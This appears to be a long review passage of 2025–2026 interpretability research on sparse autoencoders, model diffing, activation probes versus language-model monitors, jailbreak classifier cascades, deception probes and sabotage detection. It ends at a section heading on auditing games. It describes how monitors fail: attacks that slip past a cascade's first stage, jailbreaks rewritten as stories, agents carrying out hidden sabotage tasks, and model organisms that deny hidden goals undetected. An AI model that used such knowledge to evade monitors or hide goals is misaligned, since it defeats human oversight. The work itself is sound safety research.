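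## Finding what nobody had labelled: data errors, hypotheses and changes between models, 2025 to 2026

When Google DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs, it still rated them as good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made this a general claim in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that in steering, probing and unlearning, the researcher first names a concept, such as whether a text mentions dogs, and the method then acts on it. In discovery, the researcher has only a question, such as what the most-clicked headlines have in common, and the method has to supply the concept. That concept can be a familiar one, since editors may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

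Peng and colleagues argue that the weaknesses of SAEs matter less for generating hypotheses. A latent that fires on only half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea that surprise predicts clicks. A language model can then mark every headline for surprise, and the researcher can test whether the marks predict clicks without using the latent again. The test will fail if the latent was misleading.

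This explains why SAEs might do better at discovery than at detection. Whether they beat other discovery methods is a separate question that depends on the baselines. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery would matter less.

### Errors in labelled data

The question-mark latent that exposed a flaw in the harmful-intent data is a small example of discovery. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone unless they had read the data by hand. A classifier based on word and punctuation counts would probably have exposed it too, by giving the question mark a large weight.

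Smith and colleagues also mention that a trained linear probe can be read by running it over a large amount of ordinary text and looking at the tokens that score highest, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done with a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. In that dataset, an SAE latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When the team ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, it also scored highest on punctuation.

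Their other case was CoLA, an established dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUROC of 0.76. The team read the sentences labelled grammatical on which it fired, and many were ungrammatical. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may reflect the models' strictness. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

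On the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. One plausible reason is that a single latent has little capacity to fit the wrong labels. But all three had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. Someone who wanted to clean up CoLA could simply ask language models, the method used for the check.

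In both cases the team found the flaw with the SAE first and then confirmed that a baseline could find it. That is easier than finding it with the baseline from the start, so it is weaker evidence for the baseline than a comparison in which the flaw is not known in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs have a practical and a theoretical advantage. The practical one is that public SAE collections already come with descriptions of their latents. The theoretical one is that an SAE splits the difference between two classes into many separate patterns, while a linear probe combines them into one. The descriptions can mislead, however. The latent that best identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

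*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to AI-written text in general. It uses SAEs to find linguistic cues and reports that they make strong classifiers. The full-stop example shows why such cues need checking on text from other sources.

Smith and colleagues noted that a team can use an SAE from a model other than the one it is building. An SAE for Gemma 2 could check data intended for a larger model, because any flaw is in the data. But an SAE used this way is a tool for reading text, and language models are also good at reading text.

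### Hypotheses from labelled text

The most thorough contest of this kind favours SAEs. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, take a collection of texts with an outcome attached to each, such as headlines and their click rates, and look for concepts that predict the outcome. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. They turn each text into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, using an OpenAI model, and train a small SAE with about a thousand latents on the embeddings.
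2. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
3. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

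A latent can predict the outcome well while its description doesn't, so Movva and colleagues work out how much can be lost between the two. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires, Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score S(Z) is the difference between the average outcome when Z is 1 and when Z is 0, ignoring its sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the concept. They prove that

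S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − m) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

The value m measures how well the description fits the latent. It is either the share of firing texts that contain the concept or the share of texts with the concept on which the latent fires, whichever is smaller. Suppose the latent and the concept each occur in a tenth of headlines, and S(Z) is 0.30. If m is 0.9, δ is about 0.11, and the formula guarantees that the description has a separation of at least 0.19. If m is 0.7, δ is 0.33, which is larger than S(Z), so the formula guarantees nothing. The method therefore depends on accurate descriptions, and Movva and colleagues generate three for each latent and keep the best.

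HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by clustering their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, then scores and refines them. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches in the US Congress. GPT-4o-mini then marked which new texts fit each hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as significant if it still predicted the outcome at p < 0.0025 after controlling for the other 19.

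| Method | Headlines: significant (AUROC) | Speeches: significant (AUROC) | Reviews: significant (variance explained) | Significant out of 60 | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.70) | 15 (0.76) | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 8 (0.65) | 11 (0.58) | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 10 (0.64) | 12 (0.65) | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 5 (0.68) | 12 (0.78) | 20 | $11.02 |

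The SAE's lead is much larger in the number of distinct findings than in overall prediction, and the number of distinct findings is more useful to someone looking for ideas. On the reviews, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better, but its best hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

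Movva and colleagues were fairly generous to the baselines, allowing each up to 50 times their own method's budget. That still limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training examples, while the SAE method used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. The headlines are the cleanest test because every method could use all 8,800 training pairs, and the SAE method's lead in significant hypotheses was largest there. HypoGeniC was also handicapped by writing its hypotheses with the weaker GPT-4o-mini by default. Movva and colleagues argue that prompting scales badly because a language model can take in only a few examples at a time. That limit has loosened since early 2025, so a newer model might narrow the gap.

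BERTopic performs closer to HypotheSAEs than the table suggests. Movva and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover the topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. On the bills, HypotheSAEs had an F1 score (a measure of how well a method's labels matched the human ones) of 0.67 and BERTopic had 0.65, and BERTopic's descriptions were closer to the true topic names.

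HypotheSAEs also added to the findings of a well-known earlier study of the same speeches, which had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The phrase list shows that Democrats say "oil companies" more often, and one hypothesis adds that they are criticising the companies.

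Peng and Movva led both the position paper and this study, so the best evidence for the claim comes from the people making it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by changing its second step so that researchers can control for factors they already know about. Peng and colleagues also describe an application closer to AI safety, which used SAEs to find what human raters reward in chatbot training data. In some of that data, raters preferred toxic answers unusually often.

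Peng and colleagues' other main example, unlike HypotheSAEs, involves looking inside a model whose behaviour is in question. Anthropic researchers found that after a language model wrote a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before it began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Nobody could tell from the finished couplet alone whether the model had planned the rhyme or improvised it. The researchers confirmed the planning by intervening on the model, but Peng and colleagues don't mention any comparison with a rival method.

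### Describing how two models differ

When developers replace one version of a model with another, ordinary evaluations detect only the changes that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing looks for the other changes. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Some of their findings describe behaviour, such as that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does. Others concern details like garbled characters.

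Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared that approach with a method that uses only language models. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method groups similar differences into clusters, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B". The method drops clusters in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

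The SAE method runs all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses that model's SAE to find latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. It therefore does not use the activations of the two models being compared. Gemini then turns the latents into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues improved this method too, by giving Llama the prompt as well as the answer, since "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

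They judged the hypotheses by three criteria: whether they generalise to new prompts, whether they are interesting, and whether they are at a useful level of abstraction. For generalisation, a language model read pairs of answers to 500 new prompts and decided which answer fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. That gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs where the hypothesis applies / all pairs

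accuracy = pairs where it points to the correct model / pairs where it applies

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can hide a rare but serious difference between models. Kempf and colleagues compared, among others, an ordinary Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives unethical or dangerous advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%. The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. The combined score is 0.034 for dangerous advice and 0.73 for shorter answers, so a safety team ranking by it would see the shorter answers first.

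Three language models rated interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5. On the abstraction scale, a pattern in punctuation scores 1 and a broad tendency in reasoning or behaviour scores 5. Besides the Qwen pair, Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a Gemma model with a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. The table shows some of the larger differences in average scores.

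| Criterion | Measure | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Accuracy, Gemini versions | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Generalisation | Frequency, Gemma pair | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness | Rating, Qwen pair | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Rating, Gemma pair | 4.17 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Range over the three comparisons | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

Kempf and colleagues call the methods comparable on generalisation and interestingness. On the two fine-tuned models, both methods had an average accuracy above 87%. But on Gemini the SAE was nine points more accurate, though the paper's main text calls the two methods "closely matched" there. The SAE's higher frequency on Gemma is an average over only 15 hypotheses. Only the difference in abstraction is large and appears in all three comparisons. More of the language-model method's hypotheses also usually passed a check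 against the data that had produced them.

More abstract descriptions usually made the findings easier to understand in this case, though more abstract isn't always better. The newer Gemini version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The language-model method reported that it "uses tables", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw a table. But only the SAE method stated directly that the newer version used more mathematical notation. It also described the Qwen fault well: the copy gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as if it were a simple solution. That hypothesis applied to 17.2% of pairs with 96.5% accuracy, and had the highest abstraction score.

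The result weakens the case for SAEs in discovery, because the cheaper black-box method did about as well when researchers didn't specify what to look for. It also shows that a language-model baseline can become competitive when researchers work on improving it. It doesn't overturn the result on hypothesis generation, where the task was to predict an outcome across many thousands of texts.

Neither method found the planted assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the Gemma copy had it, using questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A different set of prompts might have exposed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues also suggest that access to the model's internals, which neither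 method had, could plausibly have exposed it.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. At each of the five positions, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. Averaging keeps the change that is common to all the texts and cancels out changes that vary from text to text. For example, if three texts gave differences of (2.1, −0.3), (1.9, 0.5) and (2.0, −0.2), the average would be (2, 0).

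Minder and colleagues then translated this average into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat a word and records which word the model produces. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. One of the models was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

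An agent built on GPT-5 was given the activation results and asked to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. It could also question the original and fine-tuned models, while the baseline agents could only ask questions. A second language model, which knew the answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 model organisms, some trained on false facts or harmful advice and others trained to hide a secret word. The agent with activation results did more than twice as well at naming the broad subject and over 30 times better at specific details. Average grades on a five-point scale can't differ by a factor of 30, so that number presumably compares how often the agents succeeded, which suggests that the baseline agents hardly ever got the details right.

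This white-box method won by a wide margin, but the black-box baseline was fairly weak. The baseline agents could ask only a limited number of questions and had to guess which to ask. Kempf and colleagues' language-model method instead read answers to 1,000 varied prompts, and it found the harmful advice in a model of the same kind as some that Minder and colleagues tested. A similar text-only method would have been a stronger baseline, at least for faults that show up in ordinary answers. It would probably have done worse on the secret words, which the models are trained not to reveal.

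The larger problem is that narrow fine-tuning may make the task unusually easy. If every training text is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other subjects. This produces a constant shift in its activations, present even in the first few tokens of a random web page, and averaging over thousands of pages is a very good way to find such a shift. When Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect if it had overfitted.

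Training a raw language model to be a chatbot covers many subjects, so it may not leave a single shift to find. A dangerous tendency that emerged during such training could be much harder to detect than a planted one. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. Their warning also matters for auditing benchmarks that plant behaviours by fine-tuning.

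Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though other artefacts can't be ruled out. In some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Anyone building a model organism this way may have to choose between a model that clearly has the planted flaw and one whose flaw is realistically hard to find.

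## Activation probes compared with language models that read the text, 2025 to 2026

In the SAE experiments, the baseline was usually a linear probe. A developer can watch a model in daily use with a probe or with a second language model that reads and judges each conversation. Researchers call either system a monitor. Since a probe costs almost nothing to run, most studies measure how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing it over the language model.

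### Conversations with high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages, in several languages and tones. The test data, which GPT-4o also labelled, came from six other collections, including medical transcripts, mental health posts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

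The team compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some of these models on the same synthetic messages and prompted others to say whether a conversation was high-stakes, using the probability of each possible answer as a score. They used development data to choose among four prompts, and the choice made a large difference for the small models.

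An attention-pooled probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets, beating the language models with 1 billion parameters and roughly matching those with 8 to 12 billion. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, though the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough for a monitor that blocks users directly.

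The difference in computation is much larger. By the paper's estimate, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model needs roughly two per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter monitor uses 16 billion per token, about a million times as many as the probe. The prompted 70B model uses over eight million times as many. These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the activations, which is only reasonable for whoever runs the monitored model, since they compute the activations anyway.

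Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test collections' development data improved the probe considerably, and with more examples it overtook prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models on those examples, so the probe had the advantage of extra data that might also have improved the baselines.

Hand-written prompts showed how the probe could fail. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the team removed the word "emergency". In another prompt, the word "jammer" raised the score, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. A harmful request inside a plan for a trip to Barcelona also got a lower score. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular idea of high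 stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with the labels.

### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, language models fine-tuned to stop jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, increased compute costs by 23.7%. This gave the company a practical reason to look for cheaper monitors. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the guarded model's own activations could be used to detect these jailbreaks instead, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

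They trained every method on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. The baselines were classifiers fine-tuned from smaller models in the same family, which cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people who had attacked an earlier system. They compared the methods by AUROC, limited to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to performance at very low rates.

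A probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest classifier. In a long prompt, a few dangerous words hardly change the average. An exponential moving average (EMA) works better. It goes through the tokens in order, combining each token's score sₜ with the running value:

EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁

The probe's final score is the highest value its exponential moving average (EMA) reaches. If two neighbouring tokens in a thousand score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.002, but the moving average reaches 0.75. The EMA probe's performance fell between that of the classifiers costing 2% and 9%.

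Retraining only the last layer of the guarded model to detect harmful prompts worked about as well as the 25% classifier. The team gave 4.25% as an illustrative overhead for this method. The result helps explain why probes compete with much larger monitors. A probe uses the large model's existing representation of what a prompt means, while a small classifier has to build its own. However, the large model computes that representation to answer the user, so a probe can use only the information about harm that happens to be in it. A prompted judge uses all its computation to assess harm, so it may do better.

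Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then built a stronger probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Such a probe is hard to train because the labels describe whole conversations. For example, two conversations might open with the same question about fertiliser, and only one later turn to explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the harmless shared opening. The paper's training method averages scores over 16 tokens and weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. If a position in the opening has an averaged score of −3 and a later one has 3, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the training loss.

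The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It beat a fine-tuned classifier made from a small internal model and nearly matched one made from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

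Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language-model classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores were with each other. A method that performs worse on its own can therefore still be useful in a monitor if its mistakes differ from those of the other classifiers.

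### What a two-stage monitor costs

The usual way to combine the two is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the first flags. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Anthropic built one cascade with a small language model as its first stage and another with a probe. Both used a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 as the second stage. If reading one exchange with that classifier costs 1, and flagged exchanges are of average length, the published figures give:

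| Monitor | First stage | Share passed on | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku classifier reads everything | – | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Small language model, then Haiku | 0.33 | about 10% | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe, then Haiku | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 0.055 |

In the first cascade, the small model uses about 77% of the compute because it reads all the traffic. A probe removes nearly all of that. Total compute falls by a factor of 7.9, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the new system's extra compute at about 1%.

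Suppose, as in the earlier false-alarm example, that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. The probe would pass 55,000 exchanges to the Haiku classifier. During a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which would be 500 here. Even if those 500 included all 100 harmful exchanges, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes, compared with about 10,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

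A cascade also misses whatever its first stage misses. If the probe forwards 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system stops 81. An attacker who fools the probe never faces the stronger classifier. The 2025 study therefore warned that its results might not hold against people attacking the probes directly, which it had not tested.

Anthropic did test this for the later system. Red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. In 569,000 attempts on the cascade with a language model in front, red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities. That rate would predict about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe version is more robust. The result does suggest that the saving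 didn't come with a large loss of security.

McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule, which sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. With this rule, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read only 40% of the conversations did as well as the same model reading all of them. None of their cascades beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B at its best, though they came close with less compute. The rule suits a test set in which half the examples are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the median conversation is clearly harmless and doesn't need a second check. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend the rule for a deployed system.

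### Long prompts and other changes in the data

A probe that works on short prompts may fail on the prompts people actually send. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security questions look much like them. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data also included jailbreaks and prompts padded with code repositories, which in one set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

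The baselines were three Gemini models prompted to classify each request. Eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve their results. The overall score is a weighted average of the error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows selected results. The false-alarm column uses long, harmless prompts, and the "adaptive jailbreaks" are attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

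| Monitor | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long prompts | Missed adaptive jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
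| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt, for the same reason it had performed poorly at Anthropic. The EMA probe caught almost all of them, but it takes the highest value over the whole prompt, so a million-token prompt has many harmless passages that could score high. It also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

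The chosen probe weights tokens like the attention-pooled probe of Kantamneni and colleagues, but it computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. This lets a short attack dominate its window without letting a single odd token do so. An attention probe trained on long prompts scored slightly better but cost 22 times as much to train, because a full set of activations for such prompts does not fit in the accelerators' memory.

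The paper says that one version of the new probe outperforms all the language models, but its results table gives that version an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. It is fairer to say that the best probes were comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite. Prompted language models are generally more robust than probes because they don't depend on a small training set, but they also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, and every probe and language model missed many of the adaptive jailbreaks.

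Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures presumably refer to different thresholds. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the accuracy gain is uncertain, but the cascade clearly costs less than running Flash on every prompt. The work informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

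### Lies and the instruction to lie

A lie can read exactly like an honest answer, so deception is a more promising target for probes than requests for dangerous help, which are visible in the text. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a simple method for training a deception probe, in the same work that found SAE probes weaker than dense ones. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it simple factual statements, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart.

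*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) repeats the recipe and reports that the original probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Its version of the probe reads every token of the statement except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", for example, the statement isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

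On Gemma 2 9B, this probe averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Some of the datasets came from Liar's Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which covers six settings for lying.

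The team then trained probes with 57 other pairs of instructions. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset by its test score gave 0.797, but some of that is luck from picking the best of many attempts. Probes trained directly on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So in nearly every dataset, the activations contained something that separated lies from honest answers. It may have been only a quirk of that dataset, and a probe trained on a different kind of lie didn't find it. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build probes for the specific kinds of deception they are worried about.

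*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutral examples failed after trivial rewording, but adding four writing styles to the training data was enough for them to handle new styles. The probes detected that a model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not its output was false. They could therefore be useful for detecting intent, but they can't confirm that a particular answer is a lie.

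### What activations add to the text

A developer who already has a text monitor needs to know whether a probe would improve it. Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured this by comparing a monitor that has the text and the output of a deception probe with one that has the text alone:

black-to-white boost = performance with text and activations − performance with text only

If a text monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and adding a probe raises it to 0.93, the boost is 0.03. The boost depends on whether the probe catches lies that the text monitor misses, so a probe that scores 0.80 by itself can add more than one that scores 0.92. Natarajan and colleagues stress the study's finding that deception probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play, while Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite the study as evidence that probes match or beat text monitors on many tasks.

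The gain also depends on the text monitor chosen for comparison. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a gain over a particular monitor shows only that the activations improved that monitor's predictions, not that they contain information missing from the text. If a monitor misses a contradiction in a transcript, for example, either a probe or a better text monitor could make up for the error.

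### Sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, avoided some of the difficulty of defining deception by looking for statements that the model believes to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. Nearly all the lies in it are contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model is being studied. In many transcripts, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" after an honest or dishonest answer, and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely.

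The team trained four kinds of probe on these transcripts and used them to monitor AI agents carrying out long tasks with software tools. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two test environments for sabotage, some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question to the agent's context, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in both "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores, which removes some of the bias a particular transcript might introduce.

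The main text monitor was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, which was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did. Probes kept improving with more training data up to the full dataset, and they were much worse on the smallest models.

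These are the strongest published results for probes against text monitors, though several features of the test favour the probes. The agents had explicit instructions to sabotage, which the probes could pick up from the activations but Kimi K3 could not read. The instructions don't explain everything, because the agent's own tendency to admit the sabotage, measured by the probabilities it gave to the two answers, drew on the same context and did worse than the best probe. The team left out monitors that read an agent's reasoning because it expected future models' reasoning to become less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the open-weight monitors, but only because their providers blocked many of the requests. The team also set each method's 1% threshold on the test data, whereas a deployed monitor would need a threshold fixed beforehand. The team acknowledges that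 false alarms may be a problem in practice.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The same paper tests lies that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript. In one test, Qwen and other models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge model from outside China marked the answers as truthful or deceptive. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98.

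In another test, the team used eight model organisms, versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. The denials look alike, but only denials of the real goal are lies. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of these models. The new probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that Cooney and colleagues had trained to favour one gender, and 0.63 on one that underperformed at mathematics.

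A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The team asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It needs the model's output probabilities, which some companies don't give to outside users, but no training data or activations. A lie can therefore be undetectable to someone reading the transcript and still be detectable by questioning the model.

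The eighth model organism shows a limit of both approaches. It promoted a fictional cloud company only to users whom the system prompt described as enterprise customers. In that setting, the probe detected the model's denials of this goal almost perfectly (0.997). When the system prompt described a free user, the model also denied the goal, but the probe detected only 2% of those denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free setting. An auditor who didn't know which setting activated the goal could question the model, read its activations and find nothing wrong.

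## Auditing games with hidden objectives, secrets and sandbagging, 2025

An auditor must find out whether a model has a hidden goal, keeps a secret or hides an ability, usually with less information than a monitor, which watches for a behaviour specified in advance. In 2025, researchers tested tools for this work in auditing games, with both people and AI agents as investigators.

### Anthropic's hidden objective

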